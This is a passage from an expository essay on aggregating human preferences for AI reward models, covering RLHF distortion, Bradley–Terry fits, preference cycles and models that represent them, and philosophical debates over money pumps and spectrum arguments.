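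Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a group can lose through a method's choice. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and answers comparisons according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values. The person prefers one option to another with probability σ(β × the difference in value), where σ is the logistic function and a larger β makes them more likely to pick the option they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

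Suppose an office can buy a wheelchair ramp or a better coffee machine, and β is 5. One person in ten values the ramp at 1 and the machine at 0. The others value the machine at 0.05 and the ramp at 0. The first group chooses the ramp 99% of the time. The second group hardly cares and chooses the machine 56% of the time. Overall, the machine wins 50.7% of comparisons, although its average value is 0.045, less than half the ramp's 0.1.

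If each person answers only one question, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. For large β, the Bradley–Terry fit has a distortion of at least about β, while maximal lotteries, which choose an option at random with carefully set probabilities, achieve the minimum of about β/2. RLHF can do much worse because developers also keep the trained model close to its original behaviour. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the two options in each pair are not chosen independently.

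These are worst cases, and they don't show how much value is lost in practice. The exponential result applies to training a language model, not to an adviser that picks the top option from a list. Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the few people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

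### Mixed criteria

The same averaging happens when raters apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

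| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the tests. Its training comparisons weren't labeled by criterion, so a harmful answer could still score high if it was very helpful.

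To address this, they use a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or used different criteria. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of tests and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. An adviser could use such a range to flag a recommendation that some users would strongly dislike.

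### Scores computed from features

Because a reward model computes an option's score from a description of it, even the guarantee of unanimity can fail. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the option's features. Their counterexample is easier to follow with three new laptops, whose features are measured relative to the basic model N.

| Laptop | Extra screen size | Extra battery life |
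|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the buyers want a large screen and a long battery life equally, so they rank the laptops L, M, N. The rest want a small screen and ignore the battery, so they rank them N, M, L. Buyers therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best fit puts M exactly halfway between L and N. The only weighted sum of screen size and battery life that does this gives battery life no weight.

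If we add a laptop with a slightly smaller screen than N and a much longer battery life, everyone prefers it to N, but the reward model scores it lower because of its screen. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the training data include this unanimous preference. The failure affects a broad family of training losses, including Bradley–Terry. These losses can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when a weighted sum could match it.

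A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. This means an answer could be better on every criterion and still get a lower reward.

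The paper's explanation is that disagreement discourages large differences in score, which limits how many kinds of difference the model can reflect accurately. The model favours those that are most common or largest in the training data, and may get a small, rare difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it. Choosing the training pairs carefully can help. In the paper's idealised setting, the pairs cover every kind of difference evenly and the two options are always equally far apart. A model that scores options with a weighted sum then follows unanimous preferences, but it can still contradict the majority's ranking.

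These proofs construct, for each model size, a list of options on which a model of that size fails. A model flexible enough to score every option on a list freely would rank them by Borda count and respect unanimity, so the results don't show that large reward models often fail on short lists. Still, before recommending an option, an adviser that judges by several criteria can easily check whether another option is better on all of them.

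### Raters who miss what matters

Inconsistent comparisons can also come from raters who share the same values but don't look equally closely at every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as

log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* = η + β × (value of *i* − value of *j*)

Suppose the log-odds that a rater prefers one option to another equal β times the difference in their values, plus η. The values are those the rater would assign after careful study, β measures how much of the difference the rater notices on that pair, and η is a tendency to favour one option for other reasons, such as its position or format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, and the fitted reward model recovers the right order. If β varies between pairs, the sums are generally not zero.

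Suppose three reports, U, V and W, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters can see at a glance that V is better than W, but they would have to check facts to see U's advantages. They prefer U to V 55% of the time, U to W 55% and V to W 73%. The majority picks the better report in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives V 0.63, U 0.52 and W 0, which ranks the second-best report first. More answers from equally hurried raters would only make this wrong order more certain.

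Xing also shows that, when preferences are fairly weak, the fitted scores converge to approximately those that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the observed log-odds and the differences in score, with each pair weighted by its number of questions. Subtracting those differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part, which the reward model discards. For the laptops, with equal numbers of questions for each pair, this approximation gives scores of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, close to the exact fit. The cyclic part is 0.70 on each pair, always in the direction of the cycle, and accounts for 92% of the total squared log-odds.

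Real data can be far less circular. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models and found a cyclic part of 4.2%. Chance would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes came from many people asking different questions, so the excess could reflect differences in taste or topic instead of attention. A single score per model loses little information about these votes, although even a small loss could change the order of closely matched models.

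The scores can be wrong even when the cyclic part is small. If raters favour fluent answers by the same amount in every comparison, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop. The reward model then fits the data perfectly while rewarding fluency along with quality.

Comparisons also can't show whether raters split almost evenly because two options are equally good or because they missed the difference. Response times may help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a choice revealed a little about the size of the difference, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing. But judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, and a hurried rater may answer quickly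 because they missed the difference. When a split matters, an adviser's developers can have raters check the facts and then compare the options again.

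## Can a model represent preferences that go in circles?

A model can represent a cycle if it gives a number to each pair of options instead of to each option. Write φ(x,y) for the strength of the preference for x over y. It is positive when x wins and negative when y wins, and swapping the options changes only the sign:

φ(x,y) = −φ(y,x)

Mathematicians call such a function skew-symmetric. Log-odds are skew-symmetric because odds of 7 to 3 for A over B are odds of 3 to 7 for B over A. For the three laptops, φ(A,B) and φ(B,C) are 0.847 and φ(C,A) is 0.405. Per-option scores are the special case in which φ(x,y) = *s*(x) − *s*(y). The numbers around every loop sum to zero exactly when φ has this form.

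A table with one free number for each pair can record any set of results, but it can't predict a comparison nobody has made. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) points out that the table's estimate for a pair is just the observed share of wins. A useful model has to compute φ from information about the two options, and decision theorists proposed several ways to do this long before anyone trained a reward model.

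### Cycles from stable tastes

Tversky proposed the additive-difference model in the same 1969 paper as his five gambles. In this model, a person compares two options on one criterion at a time, weighs each difference and adds up the results:

φ(x,y) = f₁(x₁ − y₁) + f₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

Here x₁ is the value of x on the first criterion, and each function f rises with the difference and changes sign when the options swap places. If every f multiplies the difference by a weight, φ is the difference between two weighted sums, and each option's sum is its score. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria that vary continuously, preferences are always transitive only if every f has this form. If some f is curved, so that small differences count for disproportionately little or much, preferences among some set of options will form a cycle.

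Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the decision analyst David Bell published independently in 1982, uses a similar formula for choices under uncertainty. The possible outcomes of chance replace the criteria, and their probabilities serve as weights. The function f reflects how much a person would regret, or be glad about, choosing one option instead of the other, with large regrets counting more than proportionally.

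Suppose a person can choose one of three bets on the draw of a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue.

| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Bet 2 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Bet 3 | $10 | $30 | $20 |

Let f square each difference and keep its sign. Bet 2 pays $10 less than Bet 1 on red, $10 less on green and $20 more on blue. The results are −100, −100 and +400, which average about +67, so the person prefers Bet 2 to Bet 1. By the same calculation, the person prefers Bet 3 to Bet 2 and Bet 1 to Bet 3, also with an average of about +67 each. The preferences form a cycle even though the person applied the same rule to all three pairs.

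The three bets offer the same chances of $10, $20 and $30, so a person who cared only about those chances would be indifferent between them. Someone who chose whichever bet pays more on most colours would also have cyclic preferences, but in the opposite direction. May's students might have used the same rule with looks, wealth and intelligence.

In 1982, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a more general theory called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It takes the strengths of preference between sure outcomes as given and allows them to form a cycle. "Bilinear" means that the strength for a gamble is the average of the strengths for its possible outcomes. If the laptop log-odds were one person's strengths of preference, a coin toss between A and C would have a strength of (−0.847 + 0.847)/2 = 0 against B, so the person would be indifferent between B and the coin toss. Expected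 utility theory is the special case in which the strength φ is a difference between two utilities.

Cycles can also arise when each option has its own score, if that score is random. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces.

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| First | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Second | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Third | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
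| Fourth | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Each die beats the next on the list two thirds of the time, and the fourth beats the first just as often. This cannot happen in Thurstone's Case V or the Bradley–Terry model, because in both, every option's score fluctuates in the same way.

### Separating the scores from the cycle

Most real comparisons contain both a ranking and some circularity. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) separate the two with the Hodge decomposition from geometry. They represent the options as points in a network, draw a line between every two options that someone has compared, and treat φ as a flow along each line. The decomposition splits this flow into differences between scores and a remainder that only goes around in loops.

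The scores are those that minimise the sum, over all compared pairs, of

(number of comparisons) × (φ(*i*,*j*) − (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))²

If people compared every pair equally often, each option's score is its average φ against all the options, with 0 for itself. For laptop A, this is (0 + 0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147. B's score is 0 and C's is −0.147. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

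| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |
| Sum of squares | 1.600 | 0.130 | 1.470 |

Three options form only one loop, so the cyclic part is the same for every pair, at a third of the loop's total of 2.10, or 0.70. The scores and the cyclic part are at right angles to each other, so their sums of squares, 0.130 and 1.470, add up to the total of 1.600, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The scores therefore account for about 8% of the total squared strength, and the cyclic part for about 92%. If only the cyclic part mattered, each laptop would beat the next one in the circle 67% of the time.

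Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. However, a remainder can exist without any cycle. One example is the earlier judge who knows the correct order of X, Y and Z but presses the wrong button one time in five. The majority results match that order, but the cyclic part still accounts for 11% of the squared log-odds, because the error rate doesn't fall as the gap between options grows. A large cyclic part therefore means that score differences fit the strengths badly, and finding cycles requires a separate check of the majority results.

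The split also depends on how φ measures strength. Log-odds are infinite when everyone agrees about a pair, as when all five people preferred red to green. Jiang and colleagues list other measures, including the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. On this measure, the laptop strengths are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the cyclic part is 93%, so the choice of measure makes little difference here. When every pair has equally many comparisons, the scores from this measure give the same order as the Borda scores.

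Another measure is the average difference in rating among people who rated both options, which can produce a cycle even from per-option scores. Suppose three guests each rate only two hotels. The first gives hotel A five stars and B three, the second gives B five and C three, and the third gives C five and A three. The average difference is two stars in every pair, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, and the best-fitting scores are all zero. An adviser that relies on ratings from different people could find such a cycle without asking anyone for a comparison.

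### Local and global cycles

As with majority results, checking every trio is enough when people have compared every pair. If φ sums to zero around each trio, some list of scores fits perfectly. When some comparisons are missing, this check can miss a longer loop. Suppose six flats form a ring, people compare each flat only with its two neighbours, and 60% prefer each flat to the next one. No trio has all three comparisons, so the check can't detect the loop, even though the log-odds around the ring sum to 2.43.

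Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into a local part, which is the circularity within trios, and a global part, which appears only in longer loops. The global part matters most for advisers that save money by comparing only similar options, because preferences can then circle through a ring of similar options unnoticed. A few comparisons between flats on opposite sides of the ring help, because they start to divide the loop into shorter ones.

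Local cycles usually do less harm to a ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose preferences might go in circles among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost all of them prefer the second group of foods to the first. The ranking is reliable for foods far apart on the list but not for neighbours. An adviser could confidently recommend the luxury foods while admitting that it can't rank them against each other.

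### A vector for each answer

The Hodge decomposition describes comparisons that people have already made, but a reward model has to evaluate new answers. One approach is to train a language model that takes two answers together and outputs φ directly. This model can represent any cycle, but its output may depend on which answer comes first, and it has to run once for every pair.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the General Preference Model to avoid both problems. It reads each answer separately and outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single score. Simple arithmetic then gives φ for any two vectors. Judging every pair among 100 answers takes 100 runs of the language model instead of 4,950. With two numbers per answer, the formula is

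φ(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping x and y changes only the sign of φ, so the order of the answers can't affect which one is preferred. The formula is also bilinear, like Fishburn's, but the averaging applies to vectors instead of gambles. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function turns φ into a preference probability. If the second number is 1 for every answer, φ becomes x₁ − y₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

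Letting both numbers vary makes cycles possible. If each vector is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, the strength φ(x,y) is the sine of the angle from x anticlockwise to y. For three arrows 120° apart, the strength from each to the next anticlockwise is sin 120° = 0.866, so each option beats the next 70% of the time.

Arrows of different lengths can reproduce the laptop results exactly. One solution is (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.847) for B and (−1, −0.405) for C. The formula then gives 1 × 0.847 − 0 × 0 = 0.847 for A against B, which matches the log-odds for that pair, and the other two pairs match as well. But the model uses six numbers to fit three results, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it describes how the buyers think.

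To represent more complex preferences, the model uses longer vectors. It applies the formula to two coordinates at a time and adds the results, with weights that depend on the question. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, the formula can reproduce any table of strengths. This includes a cycle in which each of three options beats the next 80% of the time, which a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can't represent.

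### Tests of the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on cycles they had built. They took ratings of answers on four criteria (following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness) and switched criteria between pairs. One answer might beat a second on honesty, and the second might beat a third on helpfulness. This gave four data sets of 216 to 363 examples each. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%.

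Any list of scores must get at least one of the three pairs in a cycle wrong, so the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on these cycles can't exceed 67%. The paper compares its results to random guessing, but three of the four were above 61%, close to this maximum. The test shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when they exist, but not how often people's preferences contain them, because every cycle in the test was created by changing the criterion.

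They also used RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. They trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two small language models released in 2024. With Gemma 2B, the average score was 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the best version of the General Preference Model. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was smaller, with scores of 90.6% and 91.9%.

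For *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later retrained both kinds of model and got a much smaller gain with Gemma 2B. The table compares Bradley–Terry with the two-number version of the General Preference Model on RewardBench.

| Language model | Study | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 80.3% | 5.5 points |
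| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.4% | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 0.7 points |

With Gemma 2B, the General Preference Model scored about the same in both studies, but the Bradley–Terry model scored nearly five points higher in the second. Most of the original gain therefore probably came from a weak baseline. The remaining gain may also be unrelated to cycles, because each RewardBench question has one better and one worse answer, and two answers can't form a cycle.

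Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train another language model and tested it on AlpacaEval. In all 12 comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, training with the General Preference Model gave a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry. But it also led to longer answers, which LLM judges tend to favour. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the Bradley–Terry versions did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

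### Adding a separate score

With only two coordinates, the General Preference Model can't represent an option that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose three laptops form a cycle, with arrows 120° apart, and a shop adds a fourth that nearly everyone prefers to all of them. An arrow beats only those less than 180° anticlockwise from it, and no half-circle contains all three, so no arrow can represent the fourth laptop. Such cases are common, because one option can be clearly best even when the others are hard to order.

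Huang and colleagues prove that four coordinates can be enough. They also argue that some cycles prevent a model from representing a dominant option, however many coordinates it has. But their proof of this second claim assumes one particular arrangement of the cycle's vectors, so it shows that a trained model could end up with an arrangement that rules out a dominant option, not that every arrangement would.

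Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the formula:

φ(x,y) = *r*(x) − *r*(y) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is a General Preference Model with arrows of length 1. This limits the term's size, so an answer with a high enough score *r* can rank ahead of a whole cycle. On artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended up more accurate. The General Preference Model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

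The gains on ordinary data were small. Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. With Gemma 2B, the hybrid averaged 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the better General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid averaged 71.0% and the other two both averaged 70.1%. Removing single components of the hybrid changed its Llama average by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, so its 0.9-point lead is weak evidence that the cyclic term helps.

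The hybrid also separates scores from cycles less cleanly than its formula suggests. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors of all the answers average to zero. In the version trained from Gemma 2B, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). With that average, the formula for φ gives an answer with vector (x₁, x₂) an average strength of −0.51x₁ − 0.13x₂ against the others, before any weighting. This strength depends only on the answer's own vector, so it is a score, and the "cyclic" term therefore contains part of the ranking. To measure how circular the predictions for a shortlist are, an adviser could compute φ for every pair and apply the Hodge decomposition to the results.

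### The costs of representing cycles

Models that allow cycles are harder to fit. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave, so a fitting procedure can't get stuck at a peak below the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model that computes each preference probability from the parameters of the two options can't both represent a cycle and have a concave log-likelihood.

Multiplying all three laptop vectors by −1 leaves every product in the formula unchanged, so the new vectors also fit perfectly. Halfway between the two solutions, every vector is zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair, which is a worse fit. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave, because a concave function would be at least as high at the halfway point as at the two equally good solutions.

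This shortened proof covers every such model. Each laptop wins once and loses once in the cycle, so the average of the winners' parameters across the three pairs equals the average of the losers'. If the log-likelihood were concave and the model reproduced the laptop results, an option with these average parameters would have to beat an identical copy of itself at least 66% of the time, the geometric mean of 70%, 70% and 60%. But any option beats its own copy exactly half the time.

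As a result, two training runs on the same comparisons can end with different predictions. This matters most when each option has its own free parameters, as in a league table of chatbots. It matters less for reward models, because even the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is not concave in a neural network's parameters.

Cycles also require more parameters. For ten options, a complete description of the cyclic part adds 36 numbers to the nine free scores. Makhijani and Ugander discuss the earlier Blade-Chest model, which gives each option one vector for attack and another for defence. It improves on Bradley–Terry only modestly when the vectors have few entries. It does well when the number of entries grows with the number of options, but it then has about as many parameters as a table of all the pairs. Their own model gives each option several attributes, adds noise, and predicts a win for whichever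 option is ahead on most attributes. Three attributes are enough to represent any results among three options.

The extra parameters can fit noise as if it were real preference. Suppose judges toss coins to compare ten equally good options, with the same number of tosses for every pair. The noise in the 45 log-odds is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average about 36/45, or 80%, of their squared strength is cyclic. With 100 options, the figure is 98%. A large cyclic part is meaningful only if it exceeds what chance would produce, so Xing made that comparison for the Chatbot Arena votes.

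Suppose the laptop results come from an LLM judge's ten independent answers per pair. The loop total of 2.10 then has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 answers per pair in the same proportions, it would be more than five standard errors from zero. Before letting a model represent cycles, developers can hold out some comparisons and check whether the cyclic term improves predictions of them.

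Finally, even a perfect fit doesn't produce a ranking. For the laptops, the General Preference Model would only reproduce the three results the adviser already knew. Averaging each laptop's φ would give the scores from the Hodge decomposition again and discard the cyclic part. To recommend one laptop without discarding that part, the adviser needs a rule that uses the pairwise results directly.

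## Is a preference cycle a mistake?

An adviser should know whether the cyclic part of someone's preferences is worth keeping before it looks for a rule that keeps it. Many philosophers and economists regard a cycle in one person's preferences as a mistake that the person should correct. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump, in which a person with cyclic preferences pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the option they started with. Others argue that some cycles are correct.

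### Mr. S. and the three jobs

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a cynical department head who offers a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs.

| Job | Salary |
|---|---|
| Full professor | $5,000 |
| Associate professor | $5,500 |
| Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S.'s preferences among three jobs form a cycle, but he has a sensible reason for each one. He would rather be a full professor than an associate professor who earns $500 more, because the higher rank matters more to him than the money. For the same reason, he would rather be an associate professor than an assistant professor who earns $500 more than the associate. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

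Davidson and colleagues give two arguments that the three preferences are irrational together. The first is that preferences are supposed to guide choice, and a rational choice is an option that the person ranks below no other. Mr. S. has no such option. The second is that the department head can make money from him. For $25, the department head lets Mr. S. move from assistant to associate professor, and for another $25, from associate to full professor. He then offers to make Mr. S. an assistant professor again, which Mr. S. prefers to being a full professor. If this also costs $25, Mr. S. is back where he began and $75 poorer.

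The argument's premises are easier to examine with the three laptops. Suppose one buyer has the preferences that the office majority had, A over B, B over C and C over A, and already owns A. The money-pump argument then needs five premises:

1. A person who prefers one option to another will pay at least a small amount, say $5, to swap.
2. The person's preferences stay the same throughout.
3. The person accepts every offer of something they prefer to what they have.
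4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. Preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are themselves irrational.

The first three premises imply that the buyer swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, losing $15 in the process. The last two make this loss a reason to criticize the preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, defends the fifth premise on the ground that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face. The argument would therefore still apply if nobody with cyclic preferences ever met an exploiter or lost money.

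### Seeing the pump coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick disputed the third premise in 1986, arguing that a person who sees where the swaps are leading can refuse one. If the exploiter keeps the plan secret, the loss shows only that the person knew less than the exploiter. So a convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance.

Such a person can use backward induction, working out what they would do at the last offer and then reasoning back to the first. Suppose only the final swap costs money. At that swap, the buyer would give up B for A minus $5, so accepting the second offer would lead to A minus $5. The buyer would rather keep C, so they refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which the buyer prefers to A. The buyer makes one swap and pays nothing.

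In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz found a pump that works even when the buyer foresees the later offers. The exploiter makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the buyer refuses. The buyer accepts the last offer because nothing follows it. Knowing this, the buyer also accepts the second offer, because doing so moves the final result one step further round the cycle, to something they prefer. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. Refusing it would lead to two later swaps and laptop B, while accepting it leads to A minus $5, which the buyer prefers to B.

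This reasoning has a gap because refusing the first offer is supposed to be irrational, yet the buyer has to predict that they would choose rationally after refusing it. Someone who has just made one mistake might well expect to make another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem with a different series of offers, in which the buyer again owns A and accepting any offer ends the dealing.

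| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $5 to keep A | A minus $5 | B |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

The buyer would take C at the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so the buyer would take B instead. Refusing the first offer would lead to B, and the buyer prefers A to B even after paying $5, so they pay $5 for a laptop they already own. Because every acceptance is final, the argument requires only the assumption that the buyer remains rational, and expects to remain so, after rational choices. If each preference also still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, the buyer can lose more than a million dollars at the first step of a longer series of offers.

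Critics also object that being exploitable doesn't show that a person's preferences are irrational, because an endless series of offers could exploit anyone. Suppose each offer adds to the money a person has gained so far, but anyone who accepts all the offers must return everything and pay a penalty. Accepting each offer looks profitable, and preferring more money to less isn't irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that foresight is enough to protect people in this case, since a person who expected to accept every offer would refuse the first. But the laptop buyer pays $5 because of what they foresee, so foresight doesn't protect them.

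### Sticking to a plan

The laptop buyer could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but at the third offer they would take C. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed that people should be resolute, which means choosing a plan with a good outcome and then carrying it out. As Rabinowicz explains the idea, the commitment changes the person's later judgments, so a buyer who has resolved to keep A comes to regard it as the better choice when someone offers C.

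Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If a resolute person acts against what they prefer at that moment, all things considered, the action itself is irrational. If the plan makes them prefer A to C, they escape the pump by giving up the cycle, which is the change the argument supports. They might instead keep the cycle and also care about sticking to plans. Gustafsson answers that a past decision gives no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone. This answer is less decisive than the other two because it relies on a claim about what people may rationally care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

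Rabinowicz accepts that the pump works but denies that it proves the preferences irrational. Well-founded preferences and beliefs can still cost a person money. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tomorrow into doubting a certain claim. If that happened, she would consider the claim 50% likely, but today she judges that it would still be 75% likely. She pays a bookmaker $1 for a bet that returns $5 if she is brainwashed. She also pays $15 for a bet that returns $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. Both prices are fair by her own estimates.

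If nobody brainwashes her, she loses $1. If someone does, she gains $4 on the first bet, but tomorrow she will consider $10 a fair price for the second bet and sell it back at a loss of $5, so she again ends up $1 poorer. Her judgment today is sound, yet she would lose money even if she foresaw this, provided the bookmaker will propose tomorrow's deal whatever she does today and adds a few cents to make each bet attractive.

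The comparison with cyclic preferences is imperfect, as Rabinowicz recognises. The woman disagrees with her future self, whereas the laptop buyer has the same preferences at every offer. But the example shows that a foreseeable loss isn't always a sign of faulty judgment, so we can't tell from the money pump alone whether a cycle is a mistake. The answer also depends on whether anyone could have good reasons for cyclic preferences.

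### Could a cycle be correct?

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that some preference cycles are correct judgments about what is better. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument, which uses a long series of small changes. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes an example by Rachels in which one person suffers one of 26 outcomes.

| Outcome | Duration | Pain |
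|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | excruciating |
| 2 | 100 years | slightly milder than in 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 years | slightly milder than in 2 |
| 4 | 1 million years | slightly milder than in 3 |
| … | … | … |
| 26 | 10⁵⁰ years | mild |

Making a pain slightly milder but a hundred times as long seems to make things worse, so outcome 1 seems better than 2, 2 better than 3, and so on to 26. But the mild pain of outcome 26 also seems much better than the year of agony in outcome 1, which completes a cycle. According to Pummer (2018), Derek Parfit was probably the first to explore such series seriously, in 1984, but he never used them against transitivity. Temkin did so in 1996 with an example from Rachels.

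No list of scores can agree with all these judgments. Suppose the pain falls in equal steps from an intensity of 26 to an intensity of 1. If badness is intensity times years, the first outcome scores 26, the second 2,500 and the last 10⁵⁰. These scores agree with every comparison between neighbouring outcomes, but they make the mild pain by far the worst outcome. If badness instead levels off over time, for example as intensity times years/(years + 1), the first three scores are 13, 24.8 and 24.0, and the last is 1. The mild pain is now best, as it seems it should be, but from the second outcome onwards, each longer and milder pain counts as better than the one before.

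Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, it can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. For example, duration matters most when two pains are almost equally intense, but intensity matters most when one is agony and the other is mild. Mr. S. similarly chooses between neighbouring jobs by rank, but between the top and bottom ones by salary.

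Rachels (1998) credits Temkin with identifying two further threats to transitivity: some moral principles apply only to certain comparisons, and some differences in degree can add up to a difference in kind. If Temkin is right about any of these, a per-option score can leave out part of what makes one option better than another. A number for each pair, as in the skew-symmetric models, wouldn't have this limitation.

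### Replies to Rachels and Temkin

John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that betterness is transitive because of what the word "better" means. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall", and three people can't each be taller than the next in a circle. This is a strong reply to the claim that betterness itself is cyclic. But Temkin could instead ask which of two outcomes a person should choose when there are no others. Someone facing two options has to answer that question, and grammar doesn't guarantee that the answers are transitive.

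Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues against cycles without relying on grammar. Suppose P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P, and that all three happen on distant planets that don't affect one another. Compare P, Q and R on the first, second and third planets with Q, R and P on the same planets. The first arrangement is better on every planet, so it should be better overall. But both arrangements contain the same three things, and it shouldn't matter which planet has which. A defender of cycles has to either deny that being better in every separate part always makes an arrangement better overall, or claim that location matters, and both are hard to accept.

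Other critics explain why the judgments about pain might be unreliable. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, by Alex Voorhoeve, attributes the cycle partly to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. People who use it ignore a feature on which two options are nearly alike and decide by the others. They would ignore the small drop in intensity at each of the 25 steps, then notice the total drop when comparing the first outcome with the last. Tversky predicted that the same shortcut would produce circular choices between gambles.

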